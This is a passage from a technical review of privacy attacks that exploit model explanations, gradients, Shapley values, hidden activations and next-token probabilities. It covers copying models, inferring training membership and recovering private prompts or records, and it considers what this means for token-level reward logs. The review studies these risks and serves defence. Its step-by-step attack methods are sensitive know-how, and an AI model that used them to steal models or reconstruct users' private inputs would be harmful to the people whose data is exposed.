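| One-layer network, MNIST | Same as the original | 1 | 784 |
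| Convolutional network, MNIST | 95% | 10 | 1,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75% | About a tenth as many | – |

The advantage of gradient queries shrank as the models grew. Gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two standard image networks with many layers, compared with a hundredfold for the smaller convolutional network on the same photographs. The advantage also depended on what the attacker knew about the model's architecture. Gradients helped very little when Milli and colleagues tried to copy a VGG11 network with a ResNet-18. The attacker didn't need realistic images, however. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%.

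One result suggests that smoothing gradients may not make them safe to expose. SmoothGrad, a technique for producing cleaner explanations, averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of an input. Copies of the model trained on these averages were practically as good as copies trained on raw gradients.

### Recovering an input from Shapley values

Shapley values, which SCAR uses as token-level rewards, can expose the input as well as the model. In a linear regression, the output is β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. To remove a feature, the explanation program replaces it with the value from a reference record, x⁰. Restoring feature i then changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), whichever other features are present. A Shapley value averages this change over all combinations of the others, and since the change is always the same,

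φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ)

*Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack* (Toma and Kikuchi) uses this relationship to prove that an attacker can recover another person's input exactly from that person's Shapley values. The attacker must be able to submit records to the same service, but does not need to know the coefficients or the reference record. For n features, the attacker can work out how to convert Shapley values to inputs from n + 1 suitable records of their own and the Shapley values for those records.

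Suppose a lender's linear model uses age. An attacker submits two invented applicants aged 30 and 50 and receives Shapley values of −0.2 and 0.2 for age. The value therefore rises by 0.02 per year and is zero at 40. If a stolen report on a real applicant shows a Shapley value of 0.1 for age, the applicant is 45.

Toma and Kikuchi confirmed the result on Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people with 14 features each, such as age, education and marital status. Using 1,600 of the attacker's own records, the attack recovered all 14 features for every test record. The program had estimated the Shapley values from 50 random orderings of the features instead of all of them, but this introduced no errors because every ordering gives the same answer in a linear model.

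Rounding helps, but how much depends on the coefficient. If the lender's report showed one decimal place, a value of 0.1 could stand for anything between 0.05 and 0.15, and the applicant could be anywhere from about 42 to 48. If the model gave age a tenth of the weight, the same rounding would leave a range of 50 years. A feature with a coefficient of zero always has a Shapley value of zero, so nobody can recover the feature's value from the report.

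The proof fails for nonlinear models, where a feature's contribution depends on the other features. In a toy test with four features, Toma and Kikuchi's attack recovered every value when both the model and the attack were linear regressions, but only 5% of the values when both were decision trees. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, had already shown that attackers can exploit an approximately linear relationship without an exact one. They also found that some features are hard to recover because widely different values produce similar Shapley values.

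In *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese summary of a student thesis, Toma tried to recover features from the Shapley values of neural networks and three other kinds of nonlinear model on three datasets. The attack recovered an average of 65% of the features when the attacker had 100 records and 77% with 1,600. Random guesses based on the attacker's own records did worse, but they also got many features right, so these percentages overstate what the Shapley values contributed.

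A reward model for text is also nonlinear, and each token's effect depends heavily on its neighbours. For example, "not" can raise the score of one sentence and lower that of another. The exact formula therefore does not recover the text of a response from a log of SCAR's values.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden activations

A much stronger result holds for the hidden activations of nonlinear language models. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, there is a probability of zero that different prompts ever produce the same activations, even though a transformer discards information at many points in its calculations. A function is injective if different inputs always have different outputs.

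Nikolaou and colleagues consider the hidden states that two different prompts produce at the last token. The squared distance between these states is an analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They constructed weights for which the two states differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere. If a model's initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that the states coincide is therefore zero. They then showed that a step of gradient descent changes the distribution of possible weights but keeps this probability at zero. There are finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

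The proof shows only that the states differ, so Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, to find the prompt from them. It uses the fact that the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Someone with the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer can try tokens in the first position until the model produces the recorded state, keep the match, and do the same for each following position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, compared with 50,000²⁰ for trying whole prompts.

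Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90% of them meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. It recovered every token of every prompt, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. Trying them in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from each of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their weights rounded to four bits.

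The theorem has conditions that a reward-shaping pipeline may not meet. It assumes smooth activation functions and plain gradient descent, in small or large batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof also uses the ordinary language-modelling loss, while reward training uses a different loss and usually a more complex optimizer. A developer can also make two prompts collide on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. These gaps may matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in published models whose training was not restricted to the theorem's conditions, and found no collisions.

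The weights and activations an attacker holds matter more. SIPIT needs the model's weights, but these are sometimes public. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used for rewards take activations from a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT. If a developer saved such activations at every position, someone who stole the file could download the model needed to decode it. A file with only the last token's state identifies the prompt in principle, but it is harder to decode, and Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for doing so to future work. An attacker could still check a guess by running the suspected prompt through the model and comparing the result with the saved state.

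They also proved that SIPIT tolerates noise, provided the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. The smallest distance they found between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620 in the last layer but only 0.001 in the first. If those distances are typical, recovery would be guaranteed for errors below about 0.3 in the last layer and 0.0005 in the first. The algorithm might still succeed with larger errors, since the theorem only describes when success is certain.

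### Limits from information theory

Some mathematical results work in the developer's favour. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, concerns a secret X, a signal Y that depends on it, and a third quantity Z that a program computes from Y alone. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from seeing another. Rounding attributions, averaging them or drawing them as a coloured chart cannot add information about the prompt. If the original attributions are safe to release, so is anything a program makes from them.

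The inequality applies only to signals computed "from Y alone", so it doesn't cover a dashboard that puts attributions next to the prompts, which also uses the source. It also doesn't guarantee that processed signals are safe in combination. Suppose a log shows only average rewards over pairs of prompts: 0.5 for A and B, 0.75 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C. Together, these averages give the individual rewards for A, B and C, which are 0, 1 and 0.5. In *Research highlights*, a blog post on privacy attacks, Ted describes a general theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim that an attacker can reconstruct part of a dataset from enough reasonably accurate statistics about it. A long training run produces many averages over overlapping groups of prompts, but the model changes between batches, so the equations would hold only approximately.

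Simple counting gives another limit. A reward stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so a single total reward cannot identify a long unknown response among all possible responses. For a 1,000-token response, token-level rewards of the same precision provide up to 16,000 bits. Specifying 1,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17,200 bits, and ordinary prose takes far fewer because it is predictable, so counting does little to rule out recovering the text from token-level rewards. Most of the 16,000 bits may still be useless to an attacker, because many different texts can have similar rewards.

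### What private training covers

Post-processing does not weaken a differential privacy guarantee. Let M be a private training procedure, D its training data, and g any computation on the resulting model. The result g(M(D)) falls in a set O exactly when the model M(D) falls in the set of models that g maps into O. The privacy guarantee for M covers every set of models, so it also holds for g's result with the same ε and δ. Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel and colleagues with applying this argument to explanations that depend only on a private model.

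An attribution for a private prompt depends on both the model and the prompt. In the linear example, a developer could add enough noise during training to protect everyone whose preferences shaped w. That noise would not protect the person who wrote the prompt, because a reader who knows the noisy w can still calculate w · e for every token in the vocabulary and find the ones that match a logged attribution.

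This gap is easy to overlook when the prompt is also a training record. Suppose a developer trains a model privately on a set of prompts, then computes attributions for the same prompts to study the model. The privacy guarantee limits what the finished model reveals about each prompt, but it doesn't cover the new attributions, because computing them uses the prompts again outside the private training procedure.

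Explanation methods can also have private data of their own. *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations* (Toma and Kikuchi, 2024) tests a method that explains a prediction by fitting a linear approximation around it using a separate dataset. The method adds noise to protect the records in that dataset, but its privacy guarantee does not cover the record being explained, which Toma and Kikuchi tried to reconstruct. On the Adult dataset, they recovered more of that record than random guessing would at every ε they tried, though less than they did without noise.

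On their second dataset, of film reviews, the attack's success rate was misleading. The attack had to decide which of 500 common words each review contained. Its success rate was higher with noise than without, apparently because it had learned to answer "absent" nearly every time, which is usually correct. The area under the curve, which accounts for this, fell from 0.72 without noise to 0.57 at ε = 10 in their example, where 0.5 is chance. So the noise happened to protect the explained record somewhat, but it also damaged the explanation. For a review that called a film "awful" and one of the "worst", the noisy explanation no longer properly identified those words as negative.

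Differential privacy does not keep the model secret either. The attributions 0.6 and 0.1 reveal w exactly, whether or not the developer trained it with differential privacy. With private training, the guarantee for people in the training data already covers the publication of w, but a competitor who sees the attributions still gets the reward model.

### Noisy signals and nonlinear reward models

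The exact recoveries depend on precise numbers, and small errors can have large effects. If a log rounds the attributions in the linear example to one decimal place, w₂ could lie anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4. If the second token's embedding were instead (1, 0.1), almost the same as the first token's, the reader would have to divide the difference between the two attributions by 0.1, and the same rounding would leave an uncertainty of plus or minus 1 in w₂. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, and they may hardly vary in some directions across the responses a reader sees. The reader's estimates of the weights in those directions would be very uncertain.

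A reader can average away random noise if the pipeline adds fresh, independent noise each time it scores the same response. Averaging 100 of these noisy attributions cuts the error to a tenth of that of a single one. Rounding doesn't have this weakness, because the same number rounds to the same value every time.

Nonlinearity is the larger obstacle to copying a model. In a large reward model, the gradient for a token changes with the rest of the text, so two responses give equations about two different local approximations, and someone reading the gradients cannot simply solve them together. Milli and colleagues' proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, and they left open whether it extends to two. No proof described here shows how many attributions would be enough to copy a reward model with billions of weights.

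The proofs concern exact recovery, so they are not evidence that such models are safe. An attacker may be satisfied with much less, such as a copy that usually prefers the same responses, or the name of the illness in a medical prompt. An attacker also knows things that the theorems leave out, including which words tend to follow one another and which prompts are plausible.

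## Experiments on attributions from image and tabular models

Most experiments on leakage from attributions use classifiers, which sort images or rows of a table into categories. The attributions show how much each pixel or column contributed to the category the model chose. These attacks are the closest tested relatives of an attack on token-level rewards, and some of them have impressive success rates. Oksuz and colleagues write marginal leakage, the part of an attack's success that depends on the signal, as

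Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attack, M measures its success, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries. Only e may differ between the two terms. Suppose a new attack identifies 5% of the training records with attributions and 4% without them, while an older attack identified 0.5%. The marginal leakage is one percentage point, and the other 3.5 points of improvement over the older attack come from better technique.

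### Membership from the size of gradients

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to each input feature as the attribution. Their attack computes how widely the attributions for a record vary,

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

where φ̄ is their mean, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the result is below a threshold. Attributions of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 give 0.06, while attributions of 2, −1 and −1 give 6. With a threshold of 1, the attack would call the first record a member and the second a non-member.

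The attack relies on classifiers being more confident about records they trained on. In the simplest classifier, with two categories, the gradient is p(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of one category and w is the list of weights. At p = 0.6 this is 0.24w, but at p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01w. Training tends to push the boundary between categories away from the training records, so those records end up where the output barely changes.

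To choose a threshold, the attacker uses similar data to train shadow models that imitate the target model. The attacker knows which examples were in each shadow model's training set. With three shadow models, the attack did almost as well as with the best possible threshold.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
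| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census records) | 14, before encoding | 85% | 85% | No |

A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new ones. The models for Adult and Hospital hardly overfitted, so their gradients contained little information that the attack could use. Training a model for longer made the attack more successful.

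The correlation between gradient size and membership also depended on the number of features. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial datasets of 20,000 records each, with between one and 10,000 features, and trained models on half of each dataset. Below about 100 features, there was almost no correlation, because the records lay close together and members were as likely as non-members to be near a decision boundary. The correlation appeared at around 1,000 features and weakened again when the data became too complex for the model to fit.

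The attack failed on photographs even when the model was overfitted, because gradients varied so much between images that a single threshold could not separate members from non-members.

Even where the attack worked, Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the explanation added anything when the attacker also used the model's loss on the record. The explanation would still help an attacker who could see it but not the loss.

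Shokri and colleagues also tested LIME and SmoothGrad, which compute explanations from many altered copies of the input. The attack did no better than guessing with either method. The LIME result is weak evidence that LIME is safe, because the models were trained on only 1,000 records and the raw-gradient attack also failed on Purchase in the same test. The researchers suspected that LIME and SmoothGrad leak less because the altered copies are unlike anything in the training data, which may also make the explanations less faithful to the model.

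### A separate threshold for each image

The failure on photographs turned out to be a weakness of the attack. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, replaced the single threshold with a separate comparison for each image. Their attacker trains some shadow models with the image and some without it, and records the variance of the image's attributions in each model. The attacker then checks which group better matches the variance from the target model.

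Suppose the variances for an image average 2 in models trained with it and 4 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the variances are normally distributed and the target model gives 2, that value is e², or about 7.4, times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For another image, a variance of 2 might be evidence against membership.

Huang and colleagues tested this on vision transformers pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Shokri and colleagues' threshold found 0.12% of members, barely better than chance. The new attack found 2.5% when the attributions were gradients multiplied by the input, 1.5% with plain gradients and 0.4% with integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a blank input. For the best of these, the area under the curve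 (AUC), which averages over all false-positive rates, rose only from 0.56 to 0.61, so reporting the AUC alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

The attack needs only one number summarising each explanation, so a dashboard that plotted the overall size of the attributions might supply enough information. The comparison with the older threshold shows how much the technique improved, but not how much the attributions add for an attacker who already has the model's ordinary output.

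### Attributions as a guide to further queries

*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses attributions to decide which parts of an image to change. The attack replaces the most important pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, a few per cent of the image at a time, and records how the model's confidence falls. It then repeats the process starting with the least important pixels. A classifier trained on a shadow model uses these changes, along with the loss and the image's category, to decide whether the image was in the training data. The idea is that a model relies more heavily on key details in images it trained on, so removing them reduces its confidence more.

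They tested seven explanation methods on four image datasets. They also ran a version of the attack that ignored attributions and removed patches of similar pixels. The table gives each version's AUC and the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ranges cover the seven methods.

| Dataset | Members found with attributions | Members found without | AUC with | AUC without |
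|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.3–5.2% | 3.9% | 0.932–0.940 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0–1.3% | 0.6% | 0.702–0.729 | 0.683 |
| CINIC-10 (more photographs) | 1.8–2.2% | 0.5% | 0.820–0.882 | 0.804 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.6–1.4% | 0.6% | 0.682–0.713 | 0.600 |

On CIFAR-100, four standard attacks that used only the model's output found at most 0.5% of members. Two of them reached 0.8% and 1.1% when they also queried altered copies of each image. Most of the improvement over these attacks therefore came from the new procedure, and attributions added between 0.4 and 1.3 points. A stronger earlier attack, which also used only the output, found 5.8% but needed a large extra dataset. On CINIC-10, the version without attributions did no better than the best of the four standard attacks, so attributions seem to account for nearly all the gain over them. The GTSRB figures are imprecise because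 the test had only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one or two false positives.

Removing patches is not quite the same as removing pixels. In a closer comparison on CIFAR-100, Liu, Wu and colleagues chose which pixels to remove at random and kept the rest of the attack unchanged. This version found 3.4% of members, compared with 5.0% for the full attack. Among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, that is 340 correct identifications compared with 500, with about ten non-members wrongly identified as members in each case.

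Oksuz and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 and a true-positive rate of 2.2% to 3.7% as representative of this attack. Those figures come from a control test on CIFAR-100 that took the attributions from a shadow model instead of the target. The control found fewer members than the version without attributions, so the attributions were useful only when they came from the target.

This attack succeeds only if the attacker can query the model as well as see its attributions. When Liu, Wu and colleagues gave a classifier only the attribution maps, its AUC was between 0.498 and 0.501, which is no better than chance.

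### Fifteen methods with attributions alone

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success for attackers who see only attributions. The study tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for some of these methods.

| Explanation method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
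| Anchors (image regions sufficient for the prediction) | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| Deconvolution (a modified gradient) | 16.1% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 16.4% | 43.5% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 2.4% | 24.7% | 46.4% |
| Occlusion (hiding one region at a time) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

These figures depend heavily on how Ben Hmida and colleagues set up the attack. When they trained it in the usual way, with members and non-members from the same source, it found 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10 for the seven methods they report. They got the high figures after taking the shadow model's non-members from a different source, so the attack may have partly learned to recognise where an image came from. They also ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result.

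In the main tests, the shadow model's training images were a subset of the target's, so the attacker already knew thousands of the target's training images. When Ben Hmida and colleagues used separate images on CIFAR-10, the results fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but hardly changed for some other methods. Changing the shadow model's architecture could have a larger effect. With one alternative, the result for deconvolution fell from 16.1% to zero, while the result for integrated gradients improved slightly.

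Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained a better CIFAR-100 model, raising its accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%. For integrated gradients, the share of members the attack found fell only from 16.4% to 15.2%. They conclude that the leakage comes mainly from the explanation methods and not from overfitting, which conflicts with Shokri and colleagues' results. The small drop is also what one would expect if the attack were recognising the source of the images.

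Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the leakage to three properties: sparse attributions, in which few features have large values; extreme gradients; and explanations that change a lot when the input changes slightly. Their tests of different settings partly support this. SHAP, for example, leaked less when it divided an image into fewer, larger regions. Because these properties can vary with a method's settings, they may be a better guide to risk than the method's name. But the attack used only attributions and was not compared with a matching attack on the model's predictions, so its success rates do not measure how much attributions leak beyond what predictions already reveal.

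### Recovering the record being explained

Other attacks are meant to recover the input itself. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct an image from a classifier's prediction and a heat map of the pixels that mattered. They then tested the network on predictions and heat maps from images it hadn't been trained on. They found that the heat maps improved the reconstructions compared with predictions alone, especially when the network's design preserved the position of each part of the map. Giving the attacker separate maps for several possible categories improved them further.

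An attacker could get the explanation from a stolen file, an intercepted message or a picture a user had posted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who builds a substitute model and computes heat maps from it. This improved reconstruction even when the target model provided no explanations.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao tested their attack, which uses other people's Shapley values to recover their features, on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM with four types of model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attack more reliably recovered features that had more influence on the prediction.

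These attacks do not require the record to have been in the training data. A customer who submits a new medical record to a model and saves the explanation may expose that record even if the model has memorised nothing, so reducing overfitting would not remove this risk.

Duddu and Boutet tried to infer sensitive attributes such as race and sex from explanations. Their attack worked even when the developer had removed the attribute from both the training data and the input, because other features were related to it. Oksuz and colleagues report that, across four datasets and four types of model, an attacker could guess better from explanations alone than from predictions alone. Giving the attacker both sometimes produced worse guesses than giving only the explanation. An ideal attacker could ignore the prediction, so the worse guesses must come from a limitation of the attack. Measuring zero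 or negative marginal leakage is therefore weak evidence that a signal is harmless.

Explanations that list the training records that most affected a prediction are a more direct threat. Shokri and colleagues found that a training record often appears in the explanation of its own prediction, which proves that it was in the training data. They reconstructed almost the entire training set for data with many features by repeatedly querying simple classifiers that gave such explanations. Unusual records appeared especially often, and records from minority groups were at high risk. A training log that listed the examples behind each reward would carry a similar risk, regardless of what its attributions revealed.

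### Copying the model

Milli and colleagues showed that gradients can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a small network. MEGEX, an attack by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, applies the same idea without any real images. It trains a generator to produce artificial images on which the copy and the target give different predictions, then trains the copy to match the target on those images. Training the generator requires the target's gradients, which an attacker who sees only predictions has to estimate from many extra queries. A service that explains its predictions with gradients supplies them directly.

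Oksuz and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the version without explanations needed 20 million queries to produce a copy with 81.1% accuracy. MEGEX reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million queries and 91.6% with 20 million. The two versions used closely matched networks and training settings, so most of the eightfold reduction in queries probably comes from the gradients.

A query to MEGEX's target also returns much more data than a query that returns only a prediction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a prediction has ten probabilities. If each explanation contains one number per colour value, MEGEX received about 7.7 billion numbers from its 2.5 million queries, compared with 200 million for the attack that used only predictions. A limit on queries would constrain the prediction-only attack much more, though a service might still notice 2.5 million queries.

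Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training copies on predictions alone and on predictions with explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, two simple image datasets, and by up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. However, it is hard to generalize from this work about which explanations are useful. MEGEX also worked with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on simpler datasets, but less well on CIFAR-10. In another attack, LIME and SHAP helped copy models of tabular data, but pixel-level explanations did not help with images.

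### No fixed ranking of explanation methods

Oksuz and colleagues compared 25 studies and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe. The risk depends on whether an explanation preserves the particular information an attack needs. Thirteen of the studies concern model extraction, nine membership inference and four reconstruction, with one study counted twice. The studies measure success in ways too different to combine into a ranking.

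Results for a single method can also vary widely. Some services explain a rejected loan by showing the smallest change that would have led to approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the size of that change to infer membership. On one credit dataset, their attack found 5.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it performed close to random guessing in several settings on other datasets.

Simplifying a model to explain it can also expose its training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) describes a study by Naretto and colleagues in which membership attacks worked better on simple models built to imitate complex ones than on the complex models themselves. If a developer published a small, readable approximation of a reward model, it could therefore expose more about the preference data than the original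 would.

Few experiments have used text, so the evidence has to come largely from image and tabular models. Some of it applies poorly to token rewards.

### From categories to token rewards

A reward attribution explains a score instead of a category, so in the simplest case Shokri and colleagues' attack has no basis. In the two-category classifier, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradient as the model becomes more confident. In a linear reward model, the gradient is w for every response, whether or not that response was in the training data. Large reward models are not linear, so training might leave some other trace in their attributions, but the experiments on classifiers don't show that training would make those attributions smaller.

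Processing can remove other clues about membership. One of Huang and colleagues' strongest attacks uses the sum of a record's absolute attributions. Wu and colleagues' reward method divides each absolute attribution by that sum, so the resulting shares add up to one for every response and their total can't reveal membership. An attacker could still look at how unevenly the shares are distributed. If a debugging log keeps the original attributions, it also preserves their scale. Those attributions are closely related to the ones that leaked most in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, since both multiply a gradient by the input.

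Membership also means something different in a reward-shaping pipeline. A reader of the training log already knows which prompts were in the run, so the secret is more likely to be which human comparisons trained the reward model. But the log contains attributions for responses that another model has just written. The reward model probably never trained on that exact text, although it may have trained on the same prompt. A reward model trained only once on each comparison may also have overfitted less than most of the image models in these experiments.

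The risk to the explained record seems more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on memorisation. If a developer deleted a response from a log but kept its token attributions, a reader would still know the response's length and which positions mattered most. Luo, Jiang and Xiao's results suggest that the most influential tokens would be the easiest to recover. However, a token's effect depends on the words around it, and an attacker must choose among many thousands of possible tokens instead of estimating a number such as age. A language model could help by ruling out implausible words, but it could do some of that without the attributions.

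Raw gradients would probably also make a reward model cheaper to copy, at least for someone who can submit text to it.

A matched experiment could settle much of this. A researcher would randomly split a collection of human comparisons, train a reward model on one half, and hold back the other. The attacker would receive the text and total score for responses from both halves, first without token attributions and then with them. The researcher would keep the attack, the shadow models and the number of queries the same. With at least 10,000 responses from the held-back half, the researcher could compare true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Repeating the test with raw gradients, signed attributions and the final rewards would show which processing steps reduce the leakage. Adding newly written responses to the same prompts would show whether the result applies to an actual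 training log.

As a control, the researcher could give the attacker the attributions in shuffled order. If these helped as much as the real ones, the attack would be using their overall size or spread, not which words they belong to. To test reconstruction, the researcher would have a language model try to fill in deleted words with and without the attributions. To test extraction, the researcher would train two copies of the reward model on the same responses, one from total scores alone and one from total scores and attributions, then measure how often each copy agreed with the original about which of two new responses was better.

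## Experiments on the internals of language models

Researchers have recovered prompts from language models' hidden states, next-token probabilities and gradients. They have also used such signals to test whether a model trained on a text they already had. None of these experiments involved reward training, but a reward-shaping pipeline computes most of the same signals and stores some of them.

### Prompts from hidden states

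Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm recovered prompts of up to 20 tokens. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, attacked prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. They had in mind companies that run a model's first layers on a user's device and send the hidden states to a server for the rest, and companies that give hidden states to an outside auditor to check for signs of errors or misuse. A developer who saves activations to train reward probes creates a similar collection of hidden states.

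An attacker who has the model's weights starts with placeholder embeddings, runs them through the model up to the layer in question, and compares the result with the stolen states. The attacker then adjusts the embeddings to shrink the difference and replaces each one with the nearest real token. In deep layers, the gradients become so large (around 10¹² by layer 8) that the search fails. Dong and colleagues therefore built each embedding from a fixed set of about 4,000 perpendicular directions and adjusted only the amount of each, which kept the gradients manageable.

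They tested these attacks on a 32-layer Llama 2 model with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens each. The table also gives results for earlier attacks that train a second model, called an inverter, to guess the prompt from the first model's output. Token F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovered.

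| Signal | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 2 | 52.6% | 88 |
| Hidden states, layer 8 | 48.2% | 83 |
| Hidden states, layer 16 | 31.7% | 69 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 27.4% | 75 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 (last) | 4.0% | 56 |
| Next-token probabilities | 25.4% | 75 |
| Output text | 16.2% | 76 |

The 4% for the last layer reflects a weakness of the attack, not a loss of information. The inverter that used next-token probabilities recovered 25% of the prompts, and the model computes those probabilities from the last layer's states. By the data-processing inequality, the states therefore contain at least as much information about the prompt as the probabilities do.

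Better attacks do recover prompts from the last layer. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attacked GPT-2 Small one prompt position at a time, as SIPIT does. At each position, their program adjusts an embedding for a set number of steps, lists the nearest tokens and picks the first one that reproduces the stolen state. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the longer list, but in a separate test, 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for around half of it. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods and took 0.65 seconds per token, while their program took 18 to 31.

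Most of the tokens the slower method got wrong were common ones such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. The raw count exaggerates this pattern because common words make up much of any text, but Słowikowski and Majewski found that names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. An attacker can also tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original prompt. When the program ran its recovered tokens back through the model, the mismatch with the stolen states was about ten billion times smaller for correct prompts than for incorrect ones.

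Dong and colleagues tested the attack on long prompts using the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections. With the best settings, average token F1 was about 97 to 98 on two collections of medical and mental-health questions and 92 to 95 on two collections of coding problems. The 4,112-token prompt, a medical question, scored 87. The attack recovered none of these long prompts exactly, but many mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", and someone reading the result would still learn nearly everything in the question. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming, the attack recovered between 40% and 64% of long coding prompts exactly, depending on the collection and settings.

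An attacker without the weights has a harder task. Many private models are modified versions of public ones, and Dong and colleagues could nearly always identify the public original from the hidden states. But when they trained a copy of Llama 3 to imitate the modified model and used that copy for the attack, token F1 on the mental-health prompts was at most 43.

An inverter did much better. To train it, the attacker must run their own texts through the target model and collect the hidden states. On short instructions similar to its training texts, the inverter recovered 61% exactly. On mental-health questions of around 1,000 tokens, it reached a token F1 of about 82, although it had been trained on general conversations. On coding prompts it produced nothing meaningful. It left out whole sentences, while the other attack substituted wrong words. Larger models offered no protection, since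 an inverter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached a token F1 of 91 on the mental-health questions.

### Prompts from next-token probabilities

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its last hidden state, h, by a matrix with one row, wᵢ, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For any two tokens,

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

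Suppose h has two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens with rows (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the probabilities are 1/12, 2/12, 3/12 and 6/12, the second token's log-ratio to the first is log 2, or 0.69, and the third's is log 3, or 1.10. So h is (0.69, 1.10). The fourth token's log-ratio, log 6, is the sum of the other two, so it adds no new information about h.

Llama 2 7B computes the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary from the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden state, so about 4,100 well-chosen log-probabilities reveal everything in that state. An attacker who doesn't know the output matrix, which converts the hidden state into token scores, gets the state's entries mixed together in a fixed way, but an inverter can learn to interpret the mixture.

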